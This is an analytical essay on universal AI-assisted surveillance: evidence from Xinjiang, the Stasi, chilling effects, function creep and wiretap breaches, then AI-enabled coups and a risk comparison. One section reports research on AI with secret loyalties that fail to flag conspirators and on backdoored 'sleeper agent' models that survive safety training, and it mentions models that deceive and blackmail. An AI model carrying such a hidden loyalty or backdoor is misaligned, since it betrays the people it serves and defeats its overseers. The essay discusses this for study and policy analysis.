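The EU's AI Act might need less rewriting than expected to allow the freedom tag. The tag classifies what people are doing, so it may not rely solely on profiling, and it identifies its wearer without facial recognition. European courts would probably be a bigger obstacle. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2020 that governments may order companies to keep everyone's phone and internet records only during a serious threat to national security, for a limited time and subject to independent review. Continuous video from every home would be far more intrusive than those records.

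The system would also have to cover people whom these laws barely protect. The proposed warrant rule for Section 702 would protect Americans, but American agencies could keep searching for foreigners' messages without a warrant. If one powerful country ran the world's monitoring under such rules, most of the people it watched would lack the warrant protection and couldn't vote on the law.

Bostrom's idea of building the system in advance and leaving most of it switched off might avoid some of these problems if activating it required a court order. That could work if a dangerous discovery became public and plotters still needed months to use it. But the judge would need some evidence of a threat, and universal monitoring is meant to find plots that nobody has evidence of yet.

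## What have surveillance systems done to the people under them?

No government has built anything as complete as Bostrom's panopticon. The Chinese government has come closest, in the north-western region of Xinjiang. Officials there said they wanted to find terrorists before they acted, which is much the same purpose as the panopticon's. Other systems have been far milder, but some have lasted long enough for researchers to measure their effects.

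### Whom did the police in Xinjiang flag?

About 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims live in Xinjiang, where police use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform to combine records about residents and flag people to investigate. In early 2018 Human Rights Watch, a campaigning organisation, obtained a copy of the phone app that connects officers to the platform, and a Berlin security company reverse-engineered the app. *China's Algorithms of Repression* (Human Rights Watch, 2019) describes the results. The investigators had no password and never reached the central system, so they learned more about what officers had to look for than about how the platform flagged people.

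The platform draws on cameras, checkpoints, parcel deliveries, electricity use and devices that detect nearby phones. Officers add details such as a person's height, blood type and religious practice. The app lists 36 types of people marked for special attention and 51 suspicious internet tools, including WhatsApp. Officers could investigate someone for using more electricity than normal, driving a car registered to somebody else or staying abroad "too long". Avoiding the front door and rarely socialising with neighbours also counted as suspicious.

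Most of these signs have no clear connection to terrorism, and Human Rights Watch concluded that countering genuine terrorism was not a central goal of the system. A few signs do have a clear connection, such as having relatives who carried out suicide bombings. Xinjiang had also suffered real attacks, including a 2014 market bombing in its capital, Urumqi.

The software also seems to have been simple. Much of it apparently consisted of if-then rules, such as one to investigate any driver whose name doesn't match the car's registration. The government made up for this with labour, sending 200,000 officials to visit and watch people at home. One official described colleagues whose eyes were red from trying to keep up with the work the platform generated. Capable AI would remove much of that work, so a government copying Xinjiang's system today would need far fewer people.

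Authorities in Xinjiang held up to a million people in "political education" camps, according to credible estimates. The Chinese government says it arrested nearly 13,000 terrorists there between 2014 and early 2019. Even if all those arrests were correct, the camps held as many as 77 people for each terrorist arrested. Bostrom predicted that frightened voters might accept locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. The ratio in Xinjiang was fairly close to that, though voters had no say in the policy.

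### What has come out since 2019?

A leaked Chinese police bulletin shows more clearly what happened after the platform flagged someone. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published the bulletin, which covers one week of June 2017 in southern Xinjiang, in November 2019. The platform flagged 24,412 people as suspicious. Officials sent 15,683 of them to camps and detained another 706 on criminal grounds, so about two-thirds of those flagged lost their liberty within days. The flags apparently came from crude rules, and no court reviewed the detentions.

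In 2023 Human Rights Watch reported on another leak, which covered police searches of 1.2 million phones in Urumqi over nine months. The police were looking for files on a list of supposedly violent and terrorist material, and found matches on about 1,400 phones, or roughly one in 850. More than half of the matching files were ordinary religious material, such as readings from the Quran. The software may have matched the files perfectly, but the police had put religious material on the list, and better software would not have corrected that error.

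The United Nations human rights office concluded in 2022 that China's treatment of Uyghurs and other Muslims might amount to crimes against humanity. China rejects the conclusion and says everyone in the camps had "graduated" by the end of 2019. But prosecutors in the region charged more than half a million people between 2017 and 2021, and many received long prison sentences. Independent investigators have had very little access, so it is hard to know how the platform works now.

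The government also says that Xinjiang has had no terrorist attacks since 2017. That could be true, but a state that detains roughly one in 13 members of a minority would probably prevent some attacks even if it chose the detainees at random.

The platform made persecuting Uyghurs on this scale much easier to organise. Officials could sort millions of people by small details of their lives and restrict each person's movements to a different degree, so that workers could still travel and keep the economy running. The decisions to build camps and fill them were political, though, and a defender of universal monitoring can reasonably say that a repressive government caused this harm and would have persecuted Uyghurs with or without an app.

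### Did East Germany's informers do lasting damage?

The effects of surveillance are hard to separate from those of arrests and camps, because governments that watch people intensively usually punish them too. The best attempt to separate them concerns the Stasi, East Germany's secret police. In the 1980s it had about 142,000 unofficial informers, ordinary citizens who secretly reported on their friends, neighbours and colleagues.

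*The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019) examines whether people from heavily watched parts of East Germany fared worse after reunification in 1990. Comparing places directly would not answer this, because the Stasi may have recruited more informers where people already distrusted the state or where the economy was more active. In the raw data, people from counties with more informers were slightly more trusting.

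The researchers solved this problem by using an oddity of East German government. Districts had almost no power to make their own policies, but each district's Stasi office decided how to watch its territory. Neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a district border could therefore be very similar in most respects but have different numbers of informers. The researchers compared such pairs. To exclude purely local reasons for recruiting informers, they used only the part of a county's informer density that they could predict from the rest of its district. They then followed the people who had lived in these counties, including those who later moved away.

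The average county had 38 active informers per 10,000 people. The table shows the estimated effect of having 14 more per 10,000, a typical difference between counties (one standard deviation).

| Outcome after reunification | Estimated effect of 14 more informers per 10,000 people |
|---|---|
| Trust in strangers | down 0.1 standard deviations |
| Intention to vote | down 4.5 percentage points |
| Monthly income of people in work | down €84, or over 5% |
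| Share of time unemployed | up 1.4 percentage points |
| Chance of becoming self-employed | down 1.6 percentage points |

The fall in trust is small for any one person and would move someone from the middle of the population to about the 46th percentile. The loss of income is larger, about what a person would lose by having 0.6 fewer years of schooling, and it lasted into the late 2000s.

Several checks support the result. The neighbouring counties showed no significant differences in unemployment, self-employment or voting in the early 1930s, before the Stasi existed. Voter turnout was already lower in the more heavily watched counties in 1990, two years before citizens could read their Stasi files, so the shock of discovering who had informed on them can't explain the lower turnout. The self-employment result is the weakest and was no longer clearly significant under two stricter tests.

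The effects also barely changed when Lichter and colleagues accounted for political arrests. This is the best available evidence that surveillance can cause lasting harm even without imprisonment. But it doesn't completely separate watching from punishment, because the Stasi used informers' reports to keep people out of university or block their promotion. The researchers found that education explained much of the economic damage. They attribute this to lower trust, but some of it could come from the state barring young people from studying.

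It is also unclear how well the result applies to machines. People who learn that any friend might be an informer have good reason to trust everyone less, but a camera in a necklace gives them no particular reason to suspect their neighbours. On the other hand, the study compared counties with more and fewer informers, and every county had some, so it can't show how East Germans would have fared without the Stasi. The total damage could be much larger than the figures in the table.

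### Do people avoid lawful reading when they think the state is watching?

A chilling effect occurs when people avoid lawful speech or conduct because they believe someone is watching. Researchers had a chance to look for changes in behaviour after June 2013, when newspapers began publishing Edward Snowden's documents about the NSA and many people suddenly learned of surveillance that had been going on for years.

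*Chilling Effects*, a 2016 article by the legal scholar Jonathon Penney, found that views of 48 English Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism, such as "dirty bomb", fell immediately by more than 30 per cent after the June 2013 disclosures about NSA surveillance. Penney took the subjects from a list of keywords that the Department of Homeland Security uses to monitor social media. His data covered 32 months, during which the articles received 81 million views. He fitted separate trends to the months before and after the disclosures and measured the gap between them. Without the article on Hamas, whose traffic jumped during two wars in Gaza, the drop was just under 25 per cent, and views that had been rising before the disclosures declined in the months after them.

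English Wikipedia as a whole fell by about 15 per cent at the same time, which leaves perhaps 10 percentage points of the drop unexplained. Penney also asked 415 internet users how likely they would be to avoid each subject if they knew the government was monitoring people online. Their average answer, 2.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, was slightly nearer to "unlikely" than "likely", which fits a modest effect better than a dramatic one.

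The most serious criticism is in *Second Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg* (2019). The US Justice Department had hired Salzberg, a statistician, to rebut Penney's evidence in a lawsuit that Wikipedia's parent organisation had brought against the NSA. Salzberg pointed out that views of the articles peaked in April 2013 and fell in May, before the public had heard of Snowden. The Boston Marathon bombing that April is one possible reason for the peak, since people read about terrorism after an attack and then lose interest. Salzberg also found no long-term decline in the articles' traffic through 2018.

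Salzberg worked for one side, but the early peak is visible in Penney's own graphs. *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017), a mostly favourable review in Wikipedia's community newspaper, The Signpost, points out a second problem. Penney's figures for the articles covered only desktop computers, at a time when readers were moving to phones, while his comparison figures for Wikipedia as a whole covered every platform. Some of the apparent long-term decline could therefore be due to people reading the same articles on their phones, though a gradual move to phones can't easily explain a sudden drop.

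Other researchers have found smaller effects. Penney cites a study by Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker, which found that Google searches for sensitive terms fell by about 5 per cent after the disclosures, and one by Sören Preibusch, which found that changes in people's privacy habits faded quickly. Together, these studies make a chilling effect likely, but they don't show that it is large or permanent.

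However, most of the people in these studies had little reason to expect punishment for reading an encyclopedia. Fear has a much stronger effect where punishment is likely. Many former residents of Xinjiang told Human Rights Watch that they avoided saying anything substantial. One man said people didn't know which content on their phones counted as unlawful. Vague rules like these encourage people to avoid anything that might cause trouble.

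*Science under Threat?* (Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer, 2026), a study of economists in the United States, suggests that people also censor themselves more widely than a threat strictly requires. In early 2025, a "stop list" of words the US government had flagged became public. Many were related to gender, race or the environment. Economists at universities that relied more on federal money then reduced content with the flagged words, compared with other economists in the United States and Britain. The result was similar when the researchers left out papers that acknowledged federal funding, and self-censorship seemed to explain it better than cancelled grants did. The economists were under political pressure rather than secret surveillance. But software can search every published paper for a list of words at almost no cost, which makes such a threat more believable.

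In theory, very thorough surveillance might change behaviour in a different way. *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (2025) mathematically models people who weigh their wish to dissent against the risk of punishment. If surveillance is perfect, each person either defies the authorities or censors themselves completely. The choice depends on how bold they are, and how much they wanted to dissent no longer affects it. If that is right, we can learn little about life under a freedom tag from small declines in Wikipedia traffic. Nobody has tested the prediction in a real country.

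*Chilling Effects* (Penney 2025), a book that shares the article's title, shifts the emphasis from fear of punishment to conformity. People who feel watched may start behaving as they think others expect, even when they have nothing specific to fear. Page views can't measure this conformity well, because nobody can count the unusual opinions that people never formed.

### How do counter-terrorism powers spread to other uses?

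Function creep is the spread of a surveillance system to purposes other than the one that justified it. The Patriot Act of 2001 is an unusually clear example because courts had to publish the numbers. One section let investigators search a home and tell the owner only later. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, investigators made 11,129 requests under this power in 2013. Of these, 9,401 were for drug cases and 51, or fewer than one in 200, were for terrorism. The investigators broke no rule, because Congress had never limited the power to terrorism, but the public had heard about it as part of a response to the September 11 attacks.

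Schneier and Cohn trace a similar change in mass surveillance more broadly. After 2001, officials reasoned that anyone could be an enemy, so they had to watch everyone. Police now routinely use the same kinds of tools, and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses them to find and deport people who are in the country unlawfully, and also against protesters. Congress can partly reverse this process, as it did in 2015 when it ended the indiscriminate collection of phone records, but by then governments could get much similar information from private companies.

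Number-plate cameras show how quickly surveillance can spread to new uses. Towns generally bought Flock's cameras to find stolen cars and suspects in local crimes. In May 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that local police had run more than 4,000 searches of Flock's network for immigration purposes or at the request of federal agents, even though ICE had no contract with the company. The Electronic Frontier Foundation later examined 12 million searches made over about ten months and found that more than 50 agencies had run hundreds of searches connected with protests. Also in May 2025, a Texas sheriff's office searched more than 83,000 cameras, some in states where abortion is legal, for a woman who had ended her pregnancy. The sheriff said her family feared for her safety, but records showed that deputies had opened an investigation into the fetus's death.

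ICE agents also carry an app called Mobile Fortify, which compares a photograph of someone's face with about 200 million government images. According to a government document, people could not refuse a scan, and the government would keep the photographs, including those of American citizens, for 15 years. In one Oregon case, the app gave agents two different wrong names for a detained woman.

Public pressure may limit some of these uses. In The Intercept's *The AI Doomsday Future Is Not Inevitable* (2026), the reporter Sam Biddle points out that opposition to Flock comes from across the political spectrum.

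Some function creep is harmless. Few people would object if police used a counter-terrorism camera to find a kidnapped child, and supporters of ICE can fairly say that the agency enforces laws passed by Congress. But people who accepted a system for one purpose often have no say about the next. Universal monitoring would be an extreme case of this problem, because a recording of everything everyone does would be useful for enforcing every law, including future ones.

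### What do officers do with their access?

Some misuse of surveillance has no political purpose. In 2013 the NSA's inspector general reported to a senator 12 substantiated cases since 2003 in which employees had deliberately misused the agency's interception systems. Several had spied on partners or former partners, and on his first day with access one searched for six email addresses belonging to a former girlfriend.

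Police databases have many more users. In a 2016 investigation, the Associated Press counted more than 325 cases between 2013 and 2015 in which American police employees resigned or were fired or suspended after misusing databases, and more than 250 that led to lesser penalties. That is about 190 cases a year among roughly a million police employees, or one a year for every 5,000 employees. The real rate must be higher, because many departments kept no count and rarely checked for misuse.

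Number-plate camera networks let officers track a person's movements as well as look up their address. In November 2025 state investigators in Georgia arrested the police chief of Braselton, a small town, and accused him of using the cameras to stalk and harass people. In early 2026 prosecutors in Milwaukee charged an officer who allegedly searched for the number plates of a woman he was dating and her former partner 179 times in two months. One of the two people he searched for reportedly found the searches on a website that publishes police search records.

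The networks did record these searches, which is why prosecutors could count them. But logging searches doesn't deter anyone unless someone reviews the logs, and about three searches a day for two months should have been easy to notice. Software could look for such patterns fairly cheaply.

A monitoring agency with half a million employees and the same recorded rate of misuse would have about 100 known cases a year. Each case could be more invasive than the American ones, even if that number may sound tolerable for a system meant to prevent millions of deaths. The American officers could see only where a car had been, whereas an employee of Bostrom's system who was obsessed with a former partner might be able to watch her inside her home.

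### Why do spies want the police's wiretaps?

In many countries, phone companies must be able to send the police a copy of a customer's calls when a court orders it. The equipment has to work without the customer noticing, and only a few employees know much about it. A spy who gains control of the equipment can therefore use it to secretly tap anyone in the network.

Around the time of the 2004 Olympics in Athens, intruders used interception software in Vodafone Greece's network to tap the phones of roughly 100 people, including the prime minister, Kostas Karamanlis, and several of his ministers. The software was part of the switches that routed Vodafone's calls, which came from the Swedish company Ericsson. Vodafone had not bought the separate program that police would use to manage taps, which would also have kept a record of them. The intruders planted their own software in the switches,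 turned on the interception functions directly and hid the evidence. The switches then sent copies of calls to 14 prepaid mobile phones.

The tapping went on for months. In January 2005 an update to the intruders' software accidentally blocked some text messages, and customers complained. Ericsson's engineers found the software in March. Vodafone removed it within days, which probably warned the intruders and made them much harder to trace. Greek investigators later suspected American intelligence, but no court has convicted anyone.

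A much larger case became public in October 2024. Hackers known as Salt Typhoon, whom the US government links to Chinese intelligence, had broken into American phone companies. The Wall Street Journal reported that they had reached systems the companies use for court-ordered wiretaps. In November, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency confirmed that the hackers had copied some information covered by court orders. By the end of the year, officials had counted nine American telecommunications companies affected. In August 2025, the FBI said the hackers had hit at least 200 American organisations, as well as targets in 80 countries.

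A foreign government can use a list of wiretaps to learn which of its spies the FBI has discovered, so the breach could have helped the people the wiretaps were meant to catch. Afterwards, American officials advised the public to use encrypted messages, even though the FBI had complained for years that such encryption obstructs its investigations.

Salt Typhoon got in largely through ordinary weaknesses in network equipment, and could have stolen many call records even if no wiretap system had existed. The wiretap systems made the break-in more rewarding. In Athens they played a larger part, because the intruders used Ericsson's interception functions to do the tapping.

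Both cases involved a limited number of tapped phones. Universal monitoring would let intruders spy on everyone, including judges, weapons scientists and the system's own staff. Encrypting the video in transit would help, but the software that looks for plots ordinarily has to decrypt it first, so an intruder could still see it in at least one place.

### What good has surveillance done?

Surveillance has also helped many people. In December 2025 a gunman killed two students at Brown University in Rhode Island, and two days later killed a professor near Boston. Flock's cameras helped police trace a suspicious car because a witness had already described it to them. Police found the suspect dead in a storage unit soon afterwards.

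The total number of crimes such systems solve is harder to estimate. Schneier and Cohn complain that Flock treats a match in its database as a solved crime, though some of those crimes would have been solved anyway. That is a good reason to distrust the company's totals, but the systems can still help in individual cases.

Better information can also protect innocent people from the police. In 2003 Los Angeles police arrested Juan Catalan for a murder he hadn't committed, and he spent more than five months in jail. He had been at a baseball game on the night of the murder. His lawyer found him in unused footage from a television comedy being filmed there, and phone records supported his account. With more cameras, Catalan might have been released the day he was arrested. Police who can identify a suspect on film also have less reason to stop every young man who fits a vague description.

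This is a strong argument for letting people use records in their own defence, but it works only if the accused can obtain them. The authorities in Xinjiang had enormous amounts of information about the people they detained, but the detainees had no lawyers who could ask for it. The argument also conflicts with the common privacy protection of deleting records quickly, because footage that the police delete after a week can't clear someone they arrest a month later.

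Surveillance also has public support, so governments are not simply imposing it. In a survey published in 2021, Genia Kostka and colleagues found that 67 per cent of Chinese respondents accepted face recognition, compared with 50 per cent in Britain, 48 per cent in the United States and 38 per cent in Germany. Some Chinese respondents may have hidden their real views, since people under surveillance have reason to do so. But British respondents had little to fear from answering honestly, and half of them also approved. Many people sincerely think that cameras make them safer and expect the police to watch other people.

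That expectation is often correct, because most Chinese citizens are not Uyghurs and most Americans will never need to hide from a police officer they used to date. A majority's approval is therefore limited evidence of how surveillance affects the people it is used against.

### Would a decent government avoid these harms?

If a government used surveillance only to stop mass murder, it would not run camps like those in Xinjiang or use number-plate cameras against protesters. These harms come from what officials decide to do with information, and good laws and independent courts can prevent much of the harm.

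Breaches would remain a risk even under an honest government, because intruders can steal its recordings as easily as a cruel government's. The only complete protection is not to have the recordings. Some employees would still spy on people they know, though stricter supervision would catch more of them. Chilling effects would probably shrink as people learned to trust the government, but a government can't easily prove that nobody is misusing a secret system.

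It is harder to tell whether AI surveillance would damage trust as the Stasi did. The Stasi recruited people's friends as informers and barred students from university for their opinions, which a decent government would not do. If those practices caused most of the damage, machine surveillance under such a government might cause rather little. No one has yet measured trust in a society where machines watched people closely for decades and the government did not punish dissent.

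A decent government also can't guarantee what its successors will do with the information. Before the Second World War, the Netherlands kept a careful population register that included people's religion, for ordinary administrative purposes. After Germany invaded in 1940, the occupiers used the register to help find Jews, and about three-quarters of the country's Jewish population died in the Holocaust. Historians cite the quality of the records as one of several reasons the share was so high. In March 1943, members of the Dutch resistance attacked the Amsterdam registry and tried to burn the files, but most survived.

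## Could universal monitoring help someone seize or keep power?

The German occupiers of the Netherlands took over an existing register. A monitoring system could also change hands peacefully, after an election or a change of senior staff, and its new controllers might use it to prevent anyone from ever replacing them. An official who controlled the system but didn't yet run the country could use it to take over.

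### How would watching everyone protect a ruler?

Past dictatorships needed many people to obey orders. Soldiers, clerks and informers can refuse an order, carry it out badly or tell a journalist about it. When Soviet hardliners tried to take power from Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991, they failed partly because KGB commandos would not storm the Russian parliament building. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that this reluctance limits how repressive a government can be, and that AI would remove the limit.

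AI would also reduce the number of people who could leak. Suppose each employee of a monitoring agency has a one in 10,000 chance per year of exposing an illegal operation. With 100,000 employees, somebody will almost certainly expose it within a year. If AI does most of the work and only 100 employees remain, the chance is about 1 per cent.

Monitoring could also stop an opposition from forming. Many people would join a protest of 100,000 but not a protest of ten, so opponents have to find one another before they can achieve much. Early on, a movement may consist of a few private conversations. A government that could read them might arrest the two or three organizers or have them transferred to jobs in different cities, and most citizens would never learn that the movement had existed.

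A ruler could also enforce ordinary laws selectively. Nearly everyone sometimes drives too fast, misreports a small expense or breaks a rule they have never heard of. Robert Jackson, then the US attorney general, warned in 1940 that a prosecutor could find some technical violation by almost anyone. Universal monitoring would supply the evidence. The government could prosecute its critics and ignore the same offences by its supporters. Even an honest court might convict the critics, because they would have committed the offences.

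Recordings of lawful but embarrassing conduct can be just as useful. In 1964 the FBI sent Martin Luther King a tape from hotel rooms it had bugged, with a letter that he understood as urging him to kill himself. If he had been wearing a freedom tag, the recording would have existed without agents having to plant bugs.

Finally, the people who run the system could watch everyone else without being watched. In Bostrom's design, AI and human overseers monitor the system's officers, but somebody has to control the overseers too. The system would probably catch most groups of army officers planning a coup, so it might protect an elected government from them. It would not protect the government from a coup by the people in charge of the system, who could hide their own recordings and see how everyone else was responding.

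### Opponents are easier to find than plotters

People plotting mass murder are hard to find because innocent people vastly outnumber them. Opponents of a government are usually much more common than plotters. The table covers a hypothetical country of 300 million people, where software flags 80 per cent of its targets and wrongly flags 5 per cent of everyone else.

| Target | Number in the country | Correct flags | False alarms | Precision |
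|---|---|---|---|---|
| People plotting mass murder | 300 | 240 | 15 million | 0.0016% |
| Opponents of the government | 30 million | 24 million | 13.5 million | 64% |

Software this crude would be useless for stopping plotters from causing catastrophes, but a ruler could start using it immediately, and it could be very good at repression. Missing 6 million opponents doesn't matter much to a ruler if they can't organise, and a ruler who doesn't care about innocent people can tolerate many false alarms. There is some limit to how many, because people have less reason to obey if the government punishes them anyway.

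### Whom would the AI obey?

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group could use AI to take power, even in an established democracy. Coups have traditionally required supporters in the army and the government, but the report describes several ways that AI could replace that support. A head of government could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that openly obey one person. A small group could also have sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at hacking, planning or designing weapons.

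A third danger is a secret loyalty, where an AI appears to serve its official users but works for someone else, such as an executive at the company that trained it. If developers use that AI to help train later models, it could pass the loyalty on to them.

The report covers many uses of AI besides surveillance, but a monitoring system would be an unusually good place to hide an AI's secret loyalty. The AI could help conspirators just by failing to flag them. An investigator who noticed could easily mistake this for an ordinary error, since every monitoring system misses some cases.

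Testing might not reveal the problem. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training largely failed to remove this behaviour from the biggest models. The researchers planted the behaviour deliberately, and reacting to a date is much simpler than serving a person faithfully in many situations. But somebody planting a loyalty would also act deliberately, and would have a strong reason to do it well.

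An AI could also have aims that nobody intended. Amodei rejects the claim that powerful AI will inevitably seek power, but he writes that developers have already seen models deceive, scheme and blackmail. A reader commenting on *AI-Enabled Coups* connects this risk with human coups, arguing that people who seize power through AI have to trust it and can't easily use other people to keep it in check. They may well have got rid of the staff who would have noticed it misbehaving.

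### What happened when Chinese police bought face recognition?

The best evidence about AI and political control comes from *AI-tocracy*, by Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023). They studied whether unrest in China leads local police to buy face-recognition AI, and whether the AI then reduces unrest. They used a database of news reports to find 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020, then searched nearly 3 million government purchasing contracts for deals with face-recognition companies.

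Police bought more of the technology after unrest. When unrest in an area rose by one standard deviation, purchases over the next three months rose by about 0.2 standard deviations. A fast-growing city might have both more protests and more money, so the researchers also used weather to isolate the effect of unrest. When people were protesting elsewhere in China, local conditions such as thunder affected whether a protest happened in a particular place, but they were unlikely to affect police technology budgets months later in any other way. When the researchers considered only the unrest that weather predicted, the effect was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

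It is harder to tell whether the AI worked, because police buy the most where they expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues therefore compared how much unrest rose in different areas when the weather favoured it. Where police had accumulated one standard deviation more AI, the effect of favourable weather was about a quarter smaller. Where they had combined AI with more high-resolution cameras, it was smaller by at least half. Face-recognition AI bought by public bodies such as hospitals and schools had no clear effect, so the result probably doesn't just reflect well-run cities buying more technology. But the effect of the police's AI falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance in two of the study's four versions of the main estimate. The evidence that unrest leads to AI purchases is much stronger.

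A year after buying the AI, police forces were hiring fewer people, and more of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. Two years after winning their first police contract in an area with recent unrest, the AI companies had produced about 49 per cent more software, including products for ordinary businesses. They also became about three times as likely to start exporting.

Some of those exports may help other governments do the same. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) found that autocracies and weak democracies are especially likely to import Chinese surveillance AI after unrest at home. These imports coincide with a decline in the quality of those countries' institutions. The AI may contribute to the decline, or governments that are already becoming more authoritarian may be more likely to buy it.

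None of this shows that AI can keep a government in power permanently. The Chinese Communist Party faced no serious attempt to overthrow it during the period, so the study can't show whether AI would have prevented one. Many of the events were fairly modest, such as demands for material aid, and people who don't protest may still be just as angry. The researchers say they don't attribute China's political stability mainly to AI. On the other hand, the police were using 2010s face recognition, which could identify someone in a crowd but couldn't read and understand their messages.

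### Would such a regime ever end?

In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Ćirković's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan considers what could make a dictatorship last. Stalin and Mao both ruled until they died, and their successors then relaxed the system. Caplan thinks the new leaders were no longer willing to sacrifice lives and wealth for it, partly because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. He denies that totalitarianism had become unworkable, since communist rule was very secure even while it was starving millions of people. A regime can shut out foreign influences, as North Korea has, but it will then fall behind its neighbours, who may eventually be able to remove it.

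A totalitarian world government would have no neighbouring countries. Caplan estimated a 5 per cent chance that one will emerge within 1,000 years and last at least 1,000 more. His estimate is 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries doesn't fall, and 25 per cent if it falls to one. He admits that these are guesses, and he wrote on the economics blog Econlib in 2008 that he had never lost a night's sleep over the idea.

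The difference between the last two estimates still matters because Bostrom's proposal combines surveillance with strong global governance. Bostrom concedes that if a sufficiently bad ideology or interest group captured a world government, "it could be game over for political progress", because the regime might never allow the experiments that would show people a better way to live. In a footnote to his chapter, Caplan also credits Bostrom with suggesting that a democratic world government might protect against a totalitarian one better than the present system does. Caplan replies that any world government will probably start out democratic, and that the danger is what it might become.

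Caplan did not expect better surveillance to make dictatorships last longer, because they were already good at suppressing ordinary dissidents. The main threat to them came from party insiders who hid their doubts until they reached the top. He worried more about brain scans that could expose these sceptics, and about medicine that could keep a dictator alive indefinitely.

AI might do some of what Caplan expected brain scans to do. Amodei suggests it could list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never said so. Nobody has shown that AI can do this reliably, but a party could use even a rough score to decide whom to promote, because passing over a few loyal officials by mistake would do it little harm. An AI system could also keep enforcing a dead leader's rules, which might solve the problem of succession altogether. Caplan's argument about surveillance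 was probably right in 2008, but it is much less reassuring now.

His argument that closed dictatorships stagnate may be weaker too, since Beraja and colleagues found that political repression stimulated innovation in at least one industry. Amodei also points out that even if several powers had equally good AI, each could repress its own population. But the obstacles remain very large. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* notes that a regime would have to dominate much of the world and then eliminate foreign competition, internal resistance and political change, which no regime has come close to doing.

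### Who decides what the system may do?

In early 2026, Anthropic tried to limit how the US government could use its AI. Its contracts prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). In January, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told his department to require "any lawful use" in its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree, and the company refused. In March he formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and the department ordered its removal within 180 days.

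The government reasonably argues that Anthropic's managers, unlike the government itself, don't answer to voters, and that an army can't safely depend on a supplier that might object during an operation. *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'* (Eastman, 2026) describes this as Hegseth's central point. But allowing "any lawful use" protects people only as well as the law does, and federal agencies already buy Americans' data without a warrant. Amodei thinks it would probably be constitutional for the government to record every conversation in public places. AI could then use the recordings to work out most citizens' attitudes and loyalties.

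Other companies were more accommodating. Elon Musk's xAI reportedly agreed to any lawful use. OpenAI announced an agreement within hours of Anthropic's deadline. It accepted "all lawful purposes", but said the contract also ruled out mass domestic surveillance. After criticism, it added a ban on intentionally monitoring Americans, including with purchased data. That is close to one of the limits Anthropic had wanted, but outsiders cannot check whether the department respects it because the work is classified.

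The courts have disagreed about the government's response. In August, a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. On 25 September, a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold Hegseth's other designation. Both rulings can stand for now because they concern different laws.

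Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had given the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse predicted on 20 November that the full court would probably agree (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

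The appeals panel accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. This is much the same as the worry about secret loyalties, and it would apply to any company that built a monitoring system.

Even if Anthropic eventually wins, a company's refusal is a weak safeguard when the government can turn to its competitors. Anthropic's refusal did make the disagreement public, which gave voters and Congress a chance to respond. But Anthropic was trying to protect only Americans from mass surveillance, and universal monitoring would also cover the other 96 per cent of humanity.

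### Would a democracy have to misuse it?

Information from surveillance can't keep a government in power by itself. The Stasi knew a great deal about East Germany's opposition, but in October 1989 the security forces in Leipzig let about 70,000 demonstrators march, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later. The regime fell partly because officials held back from a massacre, and AI that carries out orders might not show the same restraint.

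A government that is able to repress people won't necessarily do so. Every democracy with an army could suffer a military coup, yet most rich democracies have gone many decades without one. This is strong evidence against the claim that monitoring must lead to tyranny. However, the monitoring would have to continue indefinitely, so even a small annual risk would add up. If there were a one in 200 chance each year that somebody would capture the system and become impossible to remove, the chance of this happening within a century would be about 39 per cent.

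Refusing to build the system could also lead to despotism. In 1933 Hitler used the burning of the Reichstag as a pretext to suspend civil liberties, and an attack that killed millions would be a far stronger pretext. A government that had rejected the system might then build it in a panic, with fewer safeguards than a calmer government would have demanded. This is one of the best arguments for universal monitoring, but it holds only if the monitoring would have prevented the attack.

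### Comparing destruction with despotism

Nobody knows how likely either disaster is, but we can still work out what someone would have to believe to support universal monitoring. The decision depends on how much monitoring would change each risk and how bad each outcome would be.

Let *c* be the chance of a catastrophe over some period without monitoring, and *e* the share of that risk that monitoring would remove. Let *d* be the chance that monitoring itself leads to lasting despotism, and *r* the chance that a catastrophe would lead to it. Finally, let *k* be how bad lasting despotism would be compared with the catastrophe, so that *k* is 1 if they are equally bad. If the probabilities are fairly small, monitoring does more good than harm when:

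*d* < *c* × *e* × (1/*k* + *r*)

The table shows the highest acceptable value of *d* if monitoring would halve the risk of catastrophe and one catastrophe in ten would lead to lasting despotism.

| Chance of catastrophe without monitoring | Despotism a fifth as bad | Equally bad | Five times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 26% | 5.5% | 1.5% |
| 1% | about 2.6% | 0.55% | 0.15% |

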